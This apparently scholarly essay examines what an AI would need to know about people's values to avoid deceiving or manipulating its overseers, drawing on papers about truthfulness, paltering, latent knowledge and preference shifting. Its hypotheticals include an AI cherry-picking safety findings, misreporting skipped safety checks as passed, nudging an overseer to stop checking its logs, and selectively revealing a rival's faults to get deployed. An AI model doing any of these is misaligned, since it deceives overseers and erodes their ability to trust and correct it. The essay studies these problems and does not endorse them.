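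It is hard to think of a standard that depends less on the listener's values, although evaluators still have to decide how likely is "unacceptably likely", for the reasons Rudner gave. The standard works even for controversial questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, because it penalises only overconfident answers. But a valet who puts the right photos on top would meet the standard, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a truthful AI could still cherry-pick its evidence.

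*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines deception more broadly, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. An AI deceives someone if (1) she registers a signal from the AI, or the AI's withholding of one, (2) she responds in a way that benefits the AI and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X is true, and (3) X is false. The paper suggests measuring the benefit by the AI's own objective, such as the reward it gets in training, so we don't have to ask whether the person gained or lost, and white lies count as deception.

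The overseer's values may still affect which responses count as "appropriate". Suppose an AI doesn't report a failed test and its overseer approves a release. Approval is an appropriate response to a clean record only if she wants to release systems that pass their tests. We can safely assume this about most overseers, so applying the definition requires only a little knowledge of what people want.

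All these standards are easier to apply when people can find out the facts for themselves. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study what happens when they can't. In their example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the reports too, so they can reward correct answers about those measurements. They have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly check answers about it, although the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. The AI might learn to report its own best guess, or it might learn to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true, which would earn the same rewards in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an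 AI that honestly reports its best guess, even if the feedback is always correct.

The theorem rules out certainty that such training will work, but the training might still work most of the time. Even so, the theorem undermines the assumption that developers can make an AI truthful just by checking its answers. Again, the obstacle doesn't depend on values, since it arises even for simple facts about sunshine.

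In practice, researchers have had some success getting models to answer more truthfully without telling them what the person asking cares about. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied censored Chinese language models, because models that researchers have trained to lie may not resemble ones that became dishonest in other ways. The methods that most reliably made answers more truthful were leaving out the formatting that marks a text as a chat, putting a few examples in the prompt, and training the model further on general examples of honesty. Asking the censored model to classify its own responses detected false answers nearly as well as using an uncensored model.

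But these methods look for falsehoods, and an AI can mislead without stating any. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback, a standard way to make language models more helpful, made paltering (misleading people with true statements) more frequent and more harmful. Getting models to reason step by step also increased paltering. So an AI that has learned to please its overseers might pass a test for false statements and still leave them with false beliefs.

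### Eleven findings

Suppose an AI has eleven true findings about whether a new system is safe, which for now just means that it will run for a year without a serious accident. Six of the findings each double the odds that the system is safe, and the other five each halve them. An overseer who starts at even odds would end at 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67, if she read all eleven, but she has time to read only three.

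If the AI reports three favourable findings, her odds rise to 8 to 1 and her credence to 0.89. If it reports three unfavourable ones, her odds fall to 1 to 8 and her credence to 0.11. Two favourable findings and one unfavourable one give odds of 2 to 1 and a credence of 0.67. Each credence is the one Bayes' theorem requires given what she has read, so we would find no fault with any of them if we judged her only by that evidence.

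*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts a language model as deceiving someone if it deliberately hides or invents facts to get her to form or keep a belief that the model itself thinks is false. This covers the three unfavourable findings if the AI chose them deliberately, because the overseer ends up thinking that the system is probably unsafe, while the AI has a credence of 0.67 that it is safe. The definition less clearly covers the three favourable findings. They make the overseer much too confident that the system is safe, but the AI also thinks it is probably safe, so it hasn't given her a belief that it considers false. To catch this, we have to compare her credence with the AI's.

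An AI can do so by following a simple rule that doesn't mention anyone's values. It should report whichever three findings bring her closest to the credence she would have if she read all eleven. The rule picks two favourable findings and one unfavourable one, which gives her a credence of 0.67. Choosing at random does worse, because only 75 of the 165 possible sets of three give that credence, and another 70 would leave her thinking that the system is probably unsafe.

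So the hopeful argument is right about this case, as long as the AI knows what all the findings show. The overseer reads some of the findings so that she doesn't have to take the AI's word for everything. If she trusted it completely, it would be better for the AI to tell her only that six findings are favourable, five are not, and the answer is 0.67.

The rule works because we fixed the question in advance. It doesn't choose between the 75 sets that give 0.67, although they may affect her other beliefs differently. Suppose three of the unfavourable findings concern safeguards that the engineers left out to save money, and each doubles the odds that the system will stay within budget. The other eight findings have no bearing on cost. Someone who started at even odds that the system would stay within budget and read all eleven would end at 8 to 1 in favour.

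| What the AI reports | Credence that the system is safe | Credence that it will stay within budget |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven findings | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Two favourable findings and one missing safeguard | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One favourable finding and two missing safeguards | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Three missing safeguards | 0.11 | 0.89 |

No set of three findings would give the overseer the right answer about both safety and the budget. If her job is to decide whether the system is safe to release, the AI should report two favourable findings and one missing safeguard. But suppose someone else is in charge of safety, and the overseer has to decide whether to set aside extra money, which she will do unless she is at least 75 percent sure that the system will stay within budget. The same report would lead her to set the money aside, which she would not have done if she had read everything. She would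 decide better if the report listed two missing safeguards, although it would leave her badly wrong about safety.

The AI could try to stay neutral by adding up the squared errors on both questions and choosing the report with the smallest total. It would then choose the report with two favourable findings and one missing safeguard, which totals 0.049, over the report with one favourable finding and two missing safeguards, which totals 0.119. But this treats a mistake about cost as being as bad as a mistake about safety. If mistakes about cost counted three times as much, the totals would be 0.148 and 0.135, and the AI would choose the second report. Equal weights are also a judgment about what matters, and most people would find that judgment strange when lives are at stake.

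A report with seven findings, four favourable ones and all three missing safeguards, would give her the right credence on both questions. But it would take her more than twice as long to read, and real systems raise more than two questions, such as whether they leak private data or work worse for some users than for others. A short report can't answer every question equally well, so the problem of relevance returns. The AI needs some idea of which questions matter to her, though much less than a full account of her values.

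### Letting the overseer choose

The simplest way for the AI to avoid this choice is to answer only the questions people ask, which is how Friedl and colleagues set up their problem. Every fact in their model has a name, and people ask for the value of one named fact at a time. The overseer could ask how likely the system is to be safe, then how likely it is to stay within budget, and the AI wouldn't need to know why she asked.

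But she can't ask about something that hasn't occurred to her. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune. Nobody could have asked where it was until irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led astronomers to suspect another planet. If an AI discovered a kind of accident that no engineer had imagined, a rule of only answering questions would keep it silent, and its overseers would go on trusting the system. The narrow standard in *Truthful AI* would allow this silence, though Kenton and colleagues would count it as deception if it benefited the AI. An AI that volunteers information, however, has to judge what is important enough to interrupt someone for.

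Overseers could make that judgment in advance by setting the agenda. They might tell the AI to report anything that changes the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points or more, and after that anything that changes the cost by a tenth. The AI would then need to know only what is on the list. But people have to write the list and keep it up to date, and they may leave off something they care about, as the billionaire did when he mentioned only kindness. They may also ask the AI to help them write it, which makes them like the billionaire who wants to learn what makes a charity good. Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests that the AI should ideally tell him all the ways it might convince him and ask which he would endorse. That seems a good habit, though a long list of ways could need a summary.

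With expandable summaries, the overseer sees one line about each finding and opens the ones she wants to read in full. If a line takes one minute to read and a full finding takes ten, she could read all eleven lines and three full findings in 41 minutes, instead of spending 110 minutes reading every finding in full. She would also see that the findings divide six to five, so three favourable ones at the top of the page would mislead her much less. This may be the best of the three repairs for a small set of findings. For a record of 10,000 lines, the AI would have to group the lines under headings, and the headings would affect which lines she opened.

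Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* uses a tactic taken from Robert Goodin to show how badly a summary can go wrong. A member of Congress gives a baffling speech about a spending bill, full of acronyms and unfamiliar programmes. She then holds up a chart with a red line pointing down and says that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Her listeners accept the chart because they are desperate to make sense of the speech. An overseer with 10,000 lines and one clear heading could be in much the same position, even if every line was true and she was free to read them all.

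She can also question the AI about its summary. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification", and suggest asking whether a day's research on the topic would significantly change one's mind. Suppose she has read three favourable findings, and a day's research would lower her credence from 0.89 to 0.67. If she approves anything above 0.6, the change makes no difference, but if she requires 0.8, it reverses her decision. So the AI can't say whether the change is significant without knowing her threshold. She can avoid this problem by asking what her credence would be after the research.

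General questions protect an overseer less than specific ones. Armstrong told Christiano that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers, especially for an AI that has something to gain. If a billionaire asked a scheming valet what he was trying to achieve, the valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities. Specific questions, such as how many photos of the other nephews he left out, would expose him, but a billionaire who suspects nothing has no reason to ask them.

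Another idea is to build an AI that gives people relevant information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes finds this attractive but rejects it, because he thinks an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether people understand it. He wants the AI to notice where people are confused and work out how to clear up the confusion. He seems right about explanation. But a good maths teacher wants her students to get the right answer without caring whether that answer is 7 or 12, and an AI could have the same attitude to the questions its overseers choose.

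### Whose interests does the false belief harm?

Everything so far assumes that an AI manipulates someone's beliefs if it deliberately makes them worse. Barnhill thinks this isn't enough, and defends an extra condition with invented cases about George W. Bush. In one, Dick Cheney gets Bush to invade Iraq by flattering his image of himself as a cowboy who makes tough decisions. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush that tough decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush invades for that reason. Bush falls short of the ideals in the second case too, because invading a country to win an election is far too selfish. But Barnhill thinks that only Cheney manipulates him, and that the difference has something to do with Bush's self-interest.

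Manipulation doesn't always harm its target. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine is manipulating him for his own good. So Barnhill says that the target must fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that is *typically* not in her self-interest. She also imagines that Rove secretly works for Bush's opponent. Bush's malice towards Princeton graduates is usually cold and controlled, and helps him compete, but Rove stirs it up because he knows that this time voters will see it and turn against Bush. To count this as manipulation, Barnhill adds shortfalls that are likely not to be in the target's self-interest in the present context.

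These cases are mostly about desires and emotions, but the definition also applies to beliefs. Suppose the AI deliberately reports three unfavourable findings, and the overseer rejects a system that is probably safe. Her credence of 0.11 is far too low. But if people blame overseers for accidents and never for delays, too much caution may typically be in an overseer's self-interest. If it is also in hers on this occasion, the AI hasn't manipulated her on Barnhill's definition, but it has manipulated her if she has staked her career on releasing the system this year. The findings and her credence are the same in both versions, so we have to know her interests to tell them apart.

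An AI that never made anyone's beliefs worse would avoid manipulating beliefs under Barnhill's definition, even if it didn't know anyone's interests. The definition's condition about self-interest applies only when the AI makes someone fall short of an ideal. So the condition matters most when an AI can't avoid leaving someone wrong about something, as in the example of safety and cost. But because of this condition, a developer might also be tempted to let an AI mislead people whenever that seemed good for them.

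Self-interest is also the wrong thing to measure for overseers, because their job is to protect other people. A report that misleads an overseer is no better if it helps her career. Kenton and colleagues mention Barnhill's condition but leave it out of their own definition of manipulation, because they want to know about such influence even if the person benefits. They admit that their definition is so broad that it could include jokes and stories with plot twists. That breadth seems acceptable for an AI that advises the people in charge of it. Developers who preferred Barnhill's definition would also need a separate rule against lying, because she regards lying and manipulation as different kinds of influence.

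### Beliefs about value

The findings were about whether a system would run for a year without a serious accident. Suppose instead that an AI tells an overseer that an archive of old test records is worth protecting, and she comes to believe it. We can check some of the claims behind this belief, such as whether another copy exists and how many people used the archive last year. But two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether it is worth protecting.

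Whether an overseer's belief that something is worth protecting can be true depends on what value is. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and someone who takes the same view of value in general will say that some things are worth protecting whatever anyone thinks. On that view, the AI has to know what is valuable to know whether it has misled her. Others think the truth depends on what the overseer would value after careful reflection, so the AI has to know that instead. Error theorists think all such beliefs are false. An AI could apply their standard without knowing anyone's values, but it would have to treat the belief that children are worth protecting as a mistake.

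What looks like a belief here may also be mostly a feeling. Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they say that birthdays are exciting or diapers are gross. If the overseer thinks the archive is worth protecting because the AI has made her fond of it, the ideals for emotion may be the right ones to judge her by, even though she would say she had learned something about the archive.

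The AI could avoid taking sides by reporting that some engineers want to keep the archive and others don't, along with each group's reasons. These are facts about engineers, so anyone can check them. But it would still have to choose which reasons to explain and how fully, and a bias in that choice would be hard to discover. If the AI overrates laboratory tests, accidents may eventually reveal the mistake. It is much less clear what could reveal that it gives too much weight to the historical interest of old records.

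Christiano replied to Wei Dai that an AI should influence people's values in the way they want it to, and that he wasn't hoping for an AI that eliminates moral error. That is a reasonable aim, but the AI would have to know how people want their values to change. Wei Dai answered that people may have only a vague idea of this, in which case the result would depend largely on what the AI tends to do.

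An AI can't avoid such beliefs just by sticking to engineering questions. In the example of the eleven findings, people had already agreed on what counts as a serious accident. A system that leaks medical records may be safe if they count only injuries, but not if they also count leaks. An AI that doesn't know which definition people would choose can report the chance of an injury and the chance of a leak separately, and let the overseer decide whether a leak is serious. But to do this, it must first realize that she might care about leaks.

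## What would an AI have to know to avoid manipulating desires and emotions?

An AI that reports injuries and leaks separately only has to guess that its overseer might care about leaks. It doesn't have to know whether she ought to care about them, or whether she would mind caring more. But it may have to know such things to avoid manipulating her desires and emotions. People who say that an AI must know our values could mean at least four things.

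Suppose an overseer's job is to read an AI system's raw logs every morning, but she would rather read the system's own summary. The AI might be able to predict that she will want the summary tomorrow. It might know that she thinks she ought to want to read the logs. It might know which changes in her wants she would accept. For example, she would be glad if a colleague got her interested in the logs by explaining them, but would object if the AI did it with congratulations and a progress bar. Or it might know what is good for her, which could be to find another job, even though nobody has thought of this. An AI could know a lot about one of these things and very little about the others.

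What an AI has to know depends on the ideal. Hume's view requires knowing only what the person wants and why. Noggle's ideal also requires knowing what she thinks she ought to want, and Frankfurt's similarly requires knowing which desires she wants to act on. Railton's requires knowing what is good for her. Parfit's requires knowing still more, because reading the logs may be worth wanting for other people's sake.

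None of these ideals mentions which changes she would accept, although a follower of Hume may need to know that to object to conditioning.

Emotions differ just as much in what the AI has to know to judge them. To judge a person's joy, it has to know what she wants, but to judge her fear of a tornado, it needs to know almost nothing about her. To judge her guilt or anger, it has to know what is right, which is different from what is good for her. And if an emotion should draw attention to something in proportion to how much it matters, the AI has to know how much it matters, either to her or objectively.

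### Wants about wants

The case for learning which changes people would accept comes from work on recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show someone. A recommender rewarded for predicting what people will click on can succeed by learning their tastes or by making their tastes more predictable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping recommenders within "safe shifts", such as changes in preference that users would have undergone anyway.

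Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some users like the way a recommender changes them. If a man hopes that a cookery channel will give him a taste for vegetables, a system that protects his present tastes lets him down. The same videos might change another man in the same way without his wanting it. We could trace exactly how the videos changed each man and still not know which change was welcome. Ashton and Franklin conclude that the recommender has to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences.

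Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds of preferences about preferences. Someone can have a guilty pleasure, such as a film she enjoys but wishes she didn't. She can also have wishes about what she will like in future, which are different because a person can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, an idea that Ashton and Franklin credit to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). For example, the writer who dislikes mushrooms might be happy for a cooking class to change his taste, but not a hypnotist.

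There is some evidence that people care about this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The remaining 82 percent wouldn't necessarily accept such influence, since they may have objections they didn't mention.

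Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes, so that she can correct mistakes, such as the inference that she loves 1970s musicals.

This seems a good policy when the change is easy to describe. But asking people what they want can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that people often work out their preferences when asked, and that the wording, the order of the questions and the alternatives on offer all affect the answer. They also report that making a choice is most likely to change a person's preferences when she was already unsure of them, as somebody would be who had never considered whether she would like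 to enjoy reading logs. Ashton and Franklin admit another weakness: a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their permission.

### Which values count?

Even complete knowledge of a person's preferences might not be enough. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically. They describe a person at each moment by her cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's behaviour, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has a reward function, which scores each thing the AI might do in each situation. The AI's actions can change the situation, her cognitive state, or both.

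In the standard model, the reward function never changes, so the best behaviour is whatever earns the highest expected total. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the same person can score the same act differently at different times, so we can't add up a total until we decide which scores to use. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this now, but afterwards he would want the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

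The AI could face a similar choice about the overseer with the logs. It can leave her alone, or influence her until she no longer cares about checking things herself and is happy to rely on its summaries.

| | By her present values | By the values she would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5 | 4 |
| Influenced | 2 | 9 |

Leaving her alone scores higher on her present values, and influencing her scores higher on the values she would acquire. If we add the two columns, influence wins by 11 to 9, but this assumes that both sets of values deserve equal weight. If we give her present values a weight of *w* and the others a weight of 1 − *w*, leaving her alone scores 4 + *w* and influencing her scores 9 − 7*w*. These are equal when *w* is 5/8, so we should leave her alone if her present values deserve more weight than that, but we can't calculate whether they do.

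Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give an AI. To apply them here, suppose that the AI decides once, for the next five years, whether to influence her, and that the scores are yearly. Her values change after the first year if it influences her and otherwise stay the same.

| Objective | Choice for the overseer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score each year by the values she has that year | Influence, by 38 to 25 | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
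| Score every year by the values she ends up with | Influence, by 45 to 25 | Ignores any objection that the influence removes |
| Score every year by the values she starts with | Leave alone, by 25 to 10 | Can hold her to values she would have outgrown |
| Score by the values she would have had without the AI | Leave alone, by 25 to 10 | Gives up on helping her improve on those values |
| Score each year by her current values, but forbid any influence on them | Leave alone | May permit little except doing nothing |
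| Consider only the coming year | Leave alone, by 5 to 2 | Makes the AI less capable, and permits influence that pays off at once |
| Score by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Act only if every set of values rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave alone | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

The first objective is close to that of a recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In the overseer's case, influence lowers the score by 3 points in the first year and raises it by 4 in every later year, so there is a net gain by the end of the second. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If influence eventually leads to a higher average score than any policy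 without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will choose influence. Carroll and colleagues compare the second objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Making an AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably keep it from manipulating people. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a user's attention now but makes her distrust the recommender later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it.

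How well the third objective protects against manipulation depends on when we start. If an earlier system had already changed the overseer's values, the AI would prefer 9 to 4 and go on influencing her. An AI with this objective can also change people for the worse in pursuit of what they want now. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that scores everything by this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one after he has come to hate it.

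Under five of the eight objectives, the AI leaves the overseer alone. That result may seem right in the original case, but it looks too cautious in another case that the same numbers could describe. Suppose she dreads conflict, and the AI could help her become someone who likes challenging her managers when she thinks a system is unsafe. She would find the change unpleasant at first and be glad of it later. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed so that the influence seems desirable while the mathematics stays the same.

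Carroll and colleagues assume throughout their paper that we know every reward function and how the AI's actions would change it. An AI with this knowledge could predict perfectly what the overseer would want after any influence, but it still wouldn't know which column to use. Knowing which changes she would accept might help, but they acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express such preferences. It is also unclear when to ask her, since she may object to a change beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

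The model groups beliefs, desires and emotions together, but Carroll and colleagues note that if someone's scores change only because her beliefs do, we could score everything as she would if her beliefs were correct. Suppose the overseer would give influence a 9 only because she had come to believe, falsely, that the summaries leave nothing out. We could then ignore the second column. If she instead knows exactly what they leave out and has stopped caring, we have no such reason to prefer one column to the other. This strongly supports the asymmetry claim, although somebody still has to find out which beliefs are correct.

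### How the change comes about

Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, looks at how a person's values change rather than at which values are better. She argues that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. Similarly, if two people come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other not, we can criticise the second change without having a view about jazz. She proposes judging a change by how far the person directed the process themselves.

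There is some evidence for the claim about AI. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, and the shift lasted 14 days. This alone doesn't show whether people's final desires changed, since they may instead have acquired new beliefs about the acts they were judging.

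Self-direction seems to explain why we would object if an AI secretly trained the overseer to prefer summaries. It is harder to apply to an antidepressant, which can change what a person cares about without any reasoning on her part. We could say that she directed the change by choosing to take the drug, but not if it affected her in a way that nobody warned her about. And a person may endorse some changes she didn't direct, both before and after they happen.

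Suppose the AI openly proposes that the overseer try working from summaries for a month, and tells her that she may come to prefer them. She agrees, and can go back to the logs at any time. This is clearly better than changing her in secret. But by the end of the month she may have the new values, which give 9 to staying with summaries and only 4 to going back to the logs, so she would no longer want to go back. She could protect herself by asking a colleague who didn't take part to review the trial, or by writing down beforehand what would count as a bad result.

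An AI needs to know less about what is good for the overseer to apply Ammann's test than to apply Parfit's ideal. It still has to know what she understands about the change and whether she agreed to it. Passing the test also doesn't establish whether she would be better off afterwards, because someone can direct her own change carefully and still end up caring about the wrong things.

### How alarming should a fault report be?

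Even a brief factual report has a tone, so an AI can't avoid influencing emotions just by sticking to the facts. Suppose an AI discovers that for the past six weeks it has skipped one in fifty of the safety checks it recorded as passed. It can tell its overseer this in a sentence, but how alarmed she is will depend partly on the sentence's tone.

The AI could use the same flat tone for everything, and then it wouldn't need to know anything about her. But if she gets 200 notices a day that all look alike, this one won't stand out as much as it should. She may also take the calm wording as a sign that the fault is minor, which would give her a false belief as well as too little concern. A flat tone is also what we would expect from an AI that didn't want anyone to correct it.

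The AI could instead match its tone to what she has at stake. This works well when her job makes her stakes clear. A skipped check warrants more alarm in software that calculates drug doses than in software that sorts holiday photos. It works badly if she cares too little, like the bored overseer with the test records, because the AI would then write her a soothing report about a danger to other people. An AI that knows what frightens her could also use that knowledge to frighten her into a decision or to keep her calm.

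Or the AI could match its tone to what an average person would have at stake. A smoke alarm is equally loud for every resident, which causes little trouble because nearly everyone wants to escape a fire. The AI could likewise use the same tone with everyone when a fault might kill someone. But an average person has nothing at stake in most technical faults. If the skipped checks protected a research team's ten years of data, a tone suited to the average person would be far too calm for the team.

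The same words also affect people differently. If the word "serious" alarms one overseer twice as much as another, the AI would have to write to them differently to alarm them equally. It could learn this about each of them without learning what they value, as with the overseer who halved every risk figure.

If an overseer's job is to protect other people, the tone of the AI's report should probably depend on what those people have at stake. She and the developers could agree in advance on a few levels of warning, as weather services do, and the AI could say which level applies and why. It would then need to know little about her private values, but it would rely on a judgment about how bad various harms are. At least people would have made that judgment openly, before the AI had a fault to report. The factual part of the report needs no such agreement, since "one in fifty, for six weeks"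 is the right thing to say to any overseer.

### Is the knowledge cheap?

One could reply that AI systems already have most of the knowledge they would need. Matthew Barnett defended a version of this view in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which discusses whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, should now think it easier to give AI good values. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He argued that it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person. He said he wasn't accusing these researchers of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

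If he is right about average people, an AI can already judge fairly well how alarming most people would find a fault. How well it can judge what a particular overseer wants is less clear, though early results were encouraging. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) describes AI agents based on interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

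Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers would have scored 0.629. It scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 with no personal information. The model did much better than chance, but mostly by using general knowledge about people. The long questionnaires helped more with predicting how people differ, though the average correlation was still only about 0.20.

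Newer models haven't removed the problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a long-running Dutch survey. With no information about the respondents, GPT-5.4 chose the same answer as the real person 48 percent of the time. With background facts and earlier survey answers, the best result for any of the three models was 54 percent. The models came closest to the overall pattern of answers on subjects such as politics, values and religion, and did worst with unusual people and subjective questions. In September 2026, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how satisfied each of 93,901 people was with life. The predictions varied much less than the real answers.

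Predicting a person's reactions to someone else is hard too. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AI "twins" of 710 people who had talked to strangers on video calls. The twins' ratings of how much they liked a partner correlated with the real ratings at 0.23 to 0.24. The twins in effect correctly identified which of two people had liked the other more in 53 to 54 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

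Perhaps we shouldn't expect more, since people aren't very good at this either. *Whose Values?* (2025) studied which values people see in social media posts. A system that had seen some of a person's earlier ratings predicted her later ones with a correlation of 0.334, while the correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 0.201. An AI might understand an overseer better than her colleagues do. But its mistakes may do more harm than theirs, since her colleagues don't talk to her all day or choose everything she reads.

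All of these studies test predictions of what people will say, choose or feel, but not whether an AI knows which changes in their wants people would accept, or what is truly good for them. Some of Barnett's critics similarly objected that by "human values" he meant what people say when asked, whereas the researchers he was discussing meant what people would value after much more knowledge and reflection. GPT-4 could supply the first without the second. Knowing what an overseer would say may be enough to avoid crudely manipulating her, since she could object to the progress bar without any theory of her own good, but it isn't enough to decide whether she should learn to like conflict.

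The critics' other objection is that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Barnett's defenders could answer that developers can now use a model's own judgments as a target, by training another system to do whatever the model rates as good. That would make the target easier to specify, but it wouldn't ensure that the trained system pursued it rather than whatever got the model's approval. A con artist may know what his victim wants better than her friends do, and use that knowledge to rob her. An AI that knew every number in the overseer's table could use them to work out how soon changing the overseer would be to its advantage.

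## Can rules about method replace ideals?

A con artist's knowledge of his victim does her no harm until he uses it, so perhaps we should judge how an AI influences people rather than what they end up believing, wanting or feeling. If a rule about method worked, an AI could follow it without any ideals for belief, desire or emotion, and it would matter much less whether some ideals are more neutral than others.

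Three of the overseer's earlier problems are useful tests. In the first, an AI reports only three of its eleven findings about a system's safety, all three favourable. In the second, an assistant uses a progress bar and congratulations to keep the overseer working when she is tired and thinks she should rest. In the third, an AI reports skipped safety checks in such a soothing tone that she worries too little.

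### Rational, correct and manipulated

Some cases of manipulation give us a separate reason to look at method. The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that manipulators sometimes engage their victims' rational capacities instead of bypassing them. Klenk, who builds on Gorin's work, gives two examples. One politician, who doesn't care about the environment, learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Another makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents into angry protests, which put off undecided voters as he planned. The first politician's voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, and the second politician's opponents are angry about something that deserves anger. Klenk thinks both politicians are manipulators, although neither tries to move anyone away from the ideals for belief or emotion.

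A defender of Noggle could look for a faulty belief that Klenk has overlooked. The protesters may think protesting will hurt the second politician, and the voters presumably think the first one cares about the environment. This reply seems good for the protesters, but it is weaker for the voters if the first politician will keep her promises, because her motives then make no difference to what they get. Klenk considers adding a norm that people shouldn't act on insincere influence, but objects that manipulation would then be, more or less, getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated.

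An AI could do something similar. Suppose it wants its overseer to deploy it instead of a rival system, and shows her sound evidence that the rival has a dangerous fault. Her belief is true and well supported, and she is right to reject the rival. But an AI that shows her evidence only when this improves its chances of being deployed will keep quiet about its own faults. We can't predict that unless we know why it showed her the evidence.

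### Nothing hidden

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation, roughly intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Covertness matters because a person can't consent to influence she doesn't notice, and may fail to resist it. The corresponding rule for an AI would be to influence people only in ways they are aware of.

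The rule works best for the eleven findings. If the AI tells the overseer that it picked three favourable findings and left out eight others, she knows not to rely on them much, and the AI can tell her this without knowing what she values. The rule works less well for the progress bar, since she may know that the bar is there to keep her working and still keep working. A disclosure might spoil the soothing tone, but plenty of emotional pressure still works when people notice it. Like the parent of the nagging teenager, the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person is doing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and a website that makes cancelling a subscription so tiring that people give up.

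The overseer would need protection from these cases even if we called them pressure instead of manipulation. Klenk also worries that if manipulation ends once people notice it, the burden of preventing it shifts to the victims, who must get better at noticing. It is also hard to test whether they have noticed. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes, and that even designers don't fully understand how their systems influence users.

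The word "weaknesses" makes the definition depend on values again. People constantly rely on mental shortcuts they don't notice, and Klenk thinks influence that works through these is often legitimate. The definition can exclude such cases because it covers only influence that exploits a weakness. But a weakness in decision-making is presumably a tendency to decide badly, so we need a standard for deciding well. The overseer's urge to finish things is a weakness under some of the ideals for desire and a strength under others.

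### Revealing reasons

Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative if the influencer chose it because it would be effective, and not because they aimed to reveal reasons to the person. He first called this negligence and now calls it indifference. We can test for it by asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed any reasons. The politician with the good environmental arguments fails this test, because she would have used bad arguments if those had won more votes.

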